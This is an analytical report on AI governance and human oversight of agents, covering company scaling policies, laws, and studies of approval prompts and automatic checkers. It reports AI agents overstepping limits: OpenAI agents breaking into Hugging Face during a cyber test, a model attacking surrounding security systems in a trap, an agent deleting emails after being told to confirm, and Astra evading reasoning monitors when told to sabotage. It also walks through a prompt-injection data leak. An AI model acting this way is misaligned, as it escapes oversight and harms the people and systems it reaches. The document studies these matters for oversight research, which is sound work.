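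Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated R&D threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon match it have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, when a pause would set Anthropic back most and might matter most. In April, Anthropic made explicit that it can still pause whenever it chooses, which it could do without a policy.

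People disagree about how much was lost. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, a member of Anthropic's staff says the company had always kept the right to revise its commitments, though it was easy to think they were binding. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They think an honest policy is better than a promise nobody would keep, and they doubt that Anthropic would have paused under the old policy.

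They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. This is a good argument, but it counts against letting companies measure themselves at least as much as against promising to pause, because an independent evaluator would not have the same reason to avoid the declaration.

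The new policy does give outsiders more to examine. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. But it must get an external review of a report only if a model has crossed the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for a review, a power Anthropic gave it in April. In July, Anthropic narrowed internal access to the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework".

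A breach of the policy has no automatic penalty. Staff can report one anonymously, the company investigates, and the board hears of it. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal, which seems fair, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed work, but the change still loosened a limit the company had missed.

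OpenAI's policy still includes the word "halt", but it also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than merely having to cite competition, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

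### What happened when a model reached "Critical"

The best test of such a promise came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI rated its newest model at the time, GPT-5.6, as High for cyber risk, one level below Critical. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

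A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. One successful break-in does not show whether a model can break into many such systems. Because the threshold depends on what a model can do, an actual loss of control does not necessarily trigger the strictest rule.

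OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the break-in. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run. It also isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false.

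In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards good enough for release. The model went on sale two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted to selected users.

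OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some work, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and resumed the rest as it secured each part. This is consistent with the rule if the new controls met that standard, but OpenAI both wrote the controls and judged them sufficient. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still promising to do so, and on 1 September it applied the threshold as written in 2025.

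Even so, OpenAI lost computing power and time to the delay in a fierce competition. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the restrictions also prevent some legitimate defensive work. However, much of the caution followed from the Hugging Face break-in, which led directly to the two-week training pause. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have stopped for a test result alone.

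The evidence for the safeguards is also mixed. OpenAI built a trap based on the hardest tasks from the July test, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to sabotage a task, can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

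According to the same document, Astra powers Dots, so OpenAI was offering the model as a personal agent within a month of rating it Critical. The framework allowed this because OpenAI had judged the safeguards adequate. A capability threshold determines how carefully a company must protect a model, but it doesn't limit how much a user may let the model do alone.

### What the law requires

Laws have begun to turn these voluntary frameworks into obligations. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It has its own risk tiers for "loss of control". Publication makes it easier to catch a company that departs from its framework, but it does little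 to constrain a developer whose framework sets only modest limits.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. When the Act passed in 2024, these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

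Article 14 fits a system with one fixed job better than an agent. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and the user decides the purpose of a general-purpose agent. An agent that pays invoices may later be asked to rank job applicants. The agent also chooses its own methods, so what an overseer learned about it at the start may no longer be true.

Reed and colleagues point out a deeper difficulty. Regulation assumes that the responsible person understands a risk and can control it, but with AI, different companies hold different parts of that knowledge. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a particular bank will use it. A second company may adapt the model and add new weaknesses. The bank knows its customers but may never hear about the failures found earlier, and some failures appear only when all the parts work together. A bank clerk with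 a stop button therefore has formal authority over the system, even though nobody fully understands it.

Reed and colleagues want regulators to give the companies earlier in the chain some responsibility too, in proportion to what each knows and can prevent. They contrast agents with self-driving vehicles, for which Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides something like a driving test. Examiners can decide what a competent vehicle must do because driving is a specific activity. Nobody can set a comparable test for an agent whose next task is unknown, though a regulator could test the agent for one use at a time.

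By the three tests, Article 14 is only partly measurable. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but will find it harder to establish that a person understands an agent well enough to know when to press it. The Act provides for public authorities and fines, which company frameworks lack. But for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, developers assess their own compliance before sale. The proposed delay also suggests that the rules were under pressure before they took effect.

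The American government has relied on voluntary promises to get outsiders involved. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, while minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is less clear how much the auditor can do, since auditors are due a month before the standards and each company will pay its own. Neither deadline has yet tested whether the companies will keep their promises when doing so is against their commercial interests.

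### Military limits and the Pentagon dispute

Armed forces have had written rules on autonomous weapons for longer. The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a fixed standard for what is "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but they work for the department seeking the weapons, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

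International limits are even vaguer. After Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". US treasury secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, neither country can show that the other has broken its word. Being "involved" could also mean anything from choosing a target to reading a report afterwards.

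The clearest conflict over who sets a limit is between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which marks a supplier as a threat to national security.

Two courts have reached different conclusions about two Pentagon designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

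The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Both sides have reasonable concerns about control. An army cannot depend on a tool that its supplier might alter or restrict during an operation. But a developer that gives up all influence can no longer correct a model that misbehaves, or enforce the terms on which it agreed to supply the model. If control means that people can set and change a system's goals, the two sides disagree about which people should have that power, and making the model safer would not resolve their disagreement.

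Anthropic's two conditions were fairly clear, and it kept them even when they led to conflict with a powerful customer. In the same year, it dropped its promise to pause because rivals might overtake it. The difference may be that a developer loses some customers by refusing two uses of its model, but could lose its place among the leading companies by pausing. The courts are the most independent judges in any of these cases, but their two rulings were about what the government may do to a supplier, not whether the military should use AI in autonomous weapons.

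## How human approval works and why it weakens

Article 14, the Pentagon's directive and the clerk's sign-off on large invoices all depend on people being able to recognise a machine's mistake in time to stop it. Asking a person for approval before acting is the most common safeguard on AI agents. In experiments in 2026, the share of bad requests that people caught ranged from about one in seven to three in four.

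### From request to decision

Suppose the company asks its invoice agent to reconcile the month's bills and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a task can go wrong. One supplier's note contains instructions an attacker planted for the agent, a trick called prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the full invoice rows into a file named report.csv. Later it issues a command to email that file to the auditor. Outgoing email needs approval, so the software around the agent holds the command and shows the clerk a prompt with the file name and the recipient.

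If she approves, the software sends the email. If she refuses, the agent looks for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that this second attempt can feel like overreach when the person objected to the whole idea rather than just one command.

Nothing in the prompt looks wrong. The agent may send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The clerk can't spot the problem unless she knows what went into the file. For her approval to mean anything, she needs to know:

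- what she originally allowed, preferably in her own words
- exactly what will happen if she agrees, as the software recorded it and not as the agent describes it
- which earlier steps affect the result
- how much harm the action could do, and whether anyone could undo it

A person who approves an agent's actions also needs software that waits for her answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

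Many approval prompts give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

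Hossain and colleagues tested how the information in an approval prompt affects people's decisions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the bad requests. Adding the exact details of the command reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps reduced it to 32.5%. The last version contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a single statement, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. People who saw this version approved 24.2% of the bad requests.

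With only 20 people per version, the final improvement could be due to chance. There was also no improvement for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those bad requests with either version. Decisions also took longer with the summary of consequences, a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the conventional prompt.

### What a review is worth

A review is worth its cost when

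error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the review.

Suppose one action in a thousand is a mistake, each mistake loses $10,000, and each review takes $2 of somebody's time. Without reviews, the company loses an average of $10 per action. A reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes saves $9 of that, well above the $2 cost. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves only $1.36, which is less than the review costs. At these prices, a reviewer has to catch at least 20% of mistakes to cover the cost of reviewing.

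The loss should include only what the company cannot recover. If the bank can recall most of a mistaken payment and the real loss is $100, even a perfect reviewer saves only 10 cents per action. Reviews are therefore most valuable for actions that are expensive and irreversible. The formula also leaves out what the company loses when reviewers refuse good requests. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 85.8% of harmless requests with the summary and 91.7% with the conventional prompt.

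Reviewing an agent becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. If mistakes become ten times rarer, a perfect reviewer saves only $1 per action, and a company that watches its costs will stop paying $2 for each review. That decision is sensible if a mistake can cost at most $10,000, but bad if the agent could also make a much more expensive mistake that nobody has thought of, because the formula includes only losses that someone has estimated.

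In long tasks, the timing of a review also matters, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, checks partway through cut the time to finish by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. This is a good reason to check before the end, but the study did not measure whether the checks prevented harm.

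### A dangerous command among routine ones

The 13.6% in the example comes from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt didn't run that command, since only the text had changed.

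The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic checker, a second AI model that judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, a review in the example above would be worth 50 cents. The checker did equally well however long the session was.

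Anthropic reports that, in real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive person would approve those too. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine some requests more carefully than others, although users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different one. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

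The other comparison covers real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live company database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker.

This last comparison is the weakest of the three. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to working systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

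The experiment is stronger, because people and the checker judged the same commands. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had little reason to fear for anyone's data, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects. On the other hand, a programmer who answers hundreds of prompts a day may be more tired than a tester. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and doesn't show how any one person's attention changed over time.

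Other experiments found much higher catch rates. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Experiment | Bad requests shown to each person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
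| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Yan's bad requests included $12 travel insurance, which some people may have been happy to buy. Still, people seem to catch far more bad requests when these are common and the prompt explains them. A good agent rarely makes bad requests, so everyday approval is probably closer to the first row than to the last.

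Yan found no sign that people became more careful when they had fewer prompts to answer. In one version of the test, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven bad ones, to the user. People refused 53.9% of the bad ones, slightly fewer than when they had to review every action. However, the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up.

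### How attention and skill fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervision weakens, long before there were AI agents to supervise. She studied industrial plants in which machines did the routine work and a human operator watched for trouble. The irony is that the more advanced the system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be, because designers automate the easy parts and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies.

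An operator who only watches is badly prepared for an emergency. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual skills also deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner when the alarm sounds. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine can't do that.

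Human approval also has a problem when a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than people do. The person checking them can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, using the same human judgement that wasn't good enough to make the decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". This problem applies only partly to the invoice clerk, who can compare a payment with a delivery note without knowing how the agent reached its decision.

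Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and building systems that fail obviously. If a failure would develop too fast for a person to respond and no reliable automatic response exists, she thought nobody should build the plant unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

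Medicine offers some direct evidence about lost skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. According to the summary in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

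The AI may not have caused all of this. The study was observational, and Zhou notes that it did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may simply have been busier (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

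A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors found polyps more often while they had AI, but the trial could not show that they kept the gain.

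Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss of skill may be temporary. That would help someone who gives up AI but not someone who supervises it, because a supervisor needs the skill while the AI is in use. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on the AI, since it did not improve their results.

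### When oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge an agent's rapid stream of plans, commands and results while pursuing their own goals. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says or that fluent text is correct. With less practice at the underlying work, they become worse at noticing when these shortcuts fail.

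Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce agents that are more confident and easier to skim, and users will check their work even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a deployed system.

They suggest many remedies, several of which would suit the invoice clerk. She could write down what she expects to pay before she sees the agent's figure, so that its figure doesn't anchor hers. The company could plant a few false invoices to see whether she catches them, and give her a break or more training if she doesn't. She could also process one day's invoices each month without the agent, and share the checking with a colleague. The company should not assign approvals to anyone who gains from approving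 quickly.

The planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are especially useful because they measure the catch rate used in the review formula. Anthropic's experiment used a similar method, with one canary per tester. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, but a little less trust may improve the work of a clerk who approves nearly everything.

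Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that their remedies are affordable. Most of the remedies slow down each review, and if a review cost $10 instead of $2, the company in the example would break even with a perfect reviewer and lose money with any other. The remedies make most sense for a few actions that could cause large losses.

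### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Governments have relied on human reviewers much as software companies have. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

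Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can get round a ban on purely automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and most of the evidence suggests they can't. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. People fail to act because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and some studies found their overrides were harsher for Black defendants.

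The documents that call for meaningful human involvement don't define it precisely, but Green finds three common elements. The reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the system. American judges already had the power to overrule, and their decisions did not improve.

Green also argues that a useless safeguard can be worse than none. It makes people feel safe about adopting a flawed system, and it lets the vendor and the agency blame the official who makes the final decision. The invoice clerk could be blamed in the same way. If she approves report.csv, the record will show that she authorised the leak, although she had no way to see it from the prompt.

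Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and wait for public review and approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that machines should decide alone. It is right to put this burden of proof on the agency. Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which are harder to check than a payment. Oversight also sometimes works, as when staff at an American child welfare agency corrected many of an algorithm's errors. Both points are reasons to measure each kind of oversight, as his proposal would require.

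### Automatic checkers in place of people

If people miss most dangerous commands and a machine catches most of them, letting the machine do the checking is appealing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such checker. It doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits within the user's project. Everything else goes to a separate AI model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a harmful action. A quick first pass leans towards blocking. Any action it flags gets a second, more careful check, which reduces false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.

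In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had done something the user had not authorised, the checker missed 17%. It usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic could not fix this without making the checker worse in other ways, and it says the checker does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

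Hossain and colleagues built a different kind of checker, which tracks where the contents of each file came from, and it caught a similar share, 89.2%, of 120 simulated violations. When the checker could block actions, one agent completed 6 harmful actions in 120 attacks, down from 52, and still finished 100 harmless tasks, down from 104. But the checker needs a full record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing and the checker blocked all uncertain cases, the agent finished only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

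Keeping a person as a second check adds little if that person is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. The checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught six of those, so using both would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the earlier example, the person's review would be worth about 6 cents. A review that costs $2 would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost about $350,000 or more. A careful reviewer with good information would be worth more, but Anthropic did not test one.

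The automatic checker therefore probably makes people safer than a tired user would, but that doesn't mean it leaves them in control. If control means being able to set goals, see what is happening and change it, people don't have to approve every action, just as the managers of a delivery company don't approve every turn their drivers take. But people then have to exercise control by setting the checker's rules and finding out when it fails, and both are difficult.

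Users can add to Anthropic's rules about what to block, but the company writes the part on how to interpret a user's consent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems, and also examined commercial agents. It found that companies tend to offer AI checkers as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control these checkers.

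People also don't necessarily use the control they have. Yan let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of 140, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the bad requests that reached them, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. Yet they felt no less in control than the other groups, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that an approval system works.

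Someone also has to check the checker, a problem Bainbridge raised when she asked who notices that the alarm is broken. Anthropic supplies the agent, the checker and most of the evidence that the checker works, although it has brought in outside testers. One of them, Apollo Research, attacked the checker with synthetic cases. The checker missed 12% of them before Anthropic made improvements and 7% afterward. Repeating outside tests like this after each change to the model would do more for human control than a prompt that users approve 97% of the time.

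Anthropic's system still goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have looked at the work for hours, and has to judge a case that the agent and the checker could not resolve. A better approach, suggested by Hossain and colleagues, is to send people the cases in which the checker lacks evidence and tell them exactly what is missing.

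## How experience leads people to allow more autonomy

People tend to start cautiously and give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. A user who leaves an agent alone for hours probably did not do so on the first day. Autonomy drift is this gradual increase in autonomy without anyone making a new decision about the limits.

The invoice agent shows how one relaxation of oversight can lead to another. In January the clerk checks every small payment against the order and finds nothing wrong. By March she only glances at the daily total. Since the agent has been reliable, she raises its limit from £500 to £1,000, and then lets it handle new suppliers and foreign currencies, which are harder to get right. In September a colleague takes over her job. He learns that the agent pays bills up to £1,000 and that someone looks at the totals on Fridays. He has no reason to see this as a relaxation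 of the rules, and if the next few months go well, he may relax them further.

Each step looks like a small change from the one before, so nobody ever had to propose the September arrangement all at once. The manager who set the £500 limit might well have refused it in January.

### What Claude Code users did

The most detailed evidence of a drift toward more autonomy comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking for permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

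The longest turns also became longer, with the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth came from the most ambitious uses. Turn length didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were using autonomy that existing models could already handle. Anthropic calls the remaining gap between what models can handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang", though the gap also provides a safety margin.

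After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may have happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Either change could have shortened these turns without any individual user becoming more cautious. Changes in who uses the product and for what could also have caused part of the earlier rise in turn length.

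The figures on experience have a similar weakness. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval, so users who disliked that setting could only move towards more autonomy. All of this concerns one company's product, used mostly for programming, where people can test the results before relying on them.

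Some evidence also suggests that people give agents harder tasks over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance market, and the average rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. An AI model made these estimates, and Anthropic considers the prices too coarse to take literally. Still, the shift toward operating software matters because mistakes in deployed software can affect people who would never have seen a draft.

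### Less vigilance or a different kind of supervision

The February results could mean that experienced users have stopped paying attention or, as Anthropic favours, that they supervise differently. They let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong, whereas new users rarely need to interrupt because they have already approved each step. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so some of the extra trust was probably deserved.

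The higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped Claude because they already had the help they needed. Longer turns also give users more actions to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study, an expert's instruction led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five. If 9% of 12-action turns and 5% of five-action turns end in an interruption, experienced users interrupt 0.75% of actions and new users 1%. This comparison is rough, because expertise in a task is different from experience with Claude Code, but it shows that the increase might disappear if interruptions were measured per action.

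Reviews of finished work show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes weren't getting shorter either.

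Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That inference is shaky because reviewers comment mostly when something needs fixing, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers were just as attentive. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all four agents they compared received updates during the period and that the study did not measure code quality directly.

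In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

None of these studies measured how many harmful actions people let through, so they can't distinguish inattention from a better style of supervision. The 1,053-person experiment did measure this, and most testers missed a dangerous command that was right in front of them. Watching without any prompt could be even harder. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, describes a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes before the car drove under a truck. He was supposed to supervise it throughout,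 but his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

### How a habit became the default

By June 2026, many Claude Code users had arranged to see fewer approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing some commands to run without approval, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. By Anthropic's count, 5% of the rules allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

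Users also approved a higher share of the prompts they still saw, 97% in August compared with 93% in Anthropic's March account. If people had been pre-approving safe commands to save their attention for risky ones, the approval rate should have fallen. But the two figures may not cover the same kinds of prompt.

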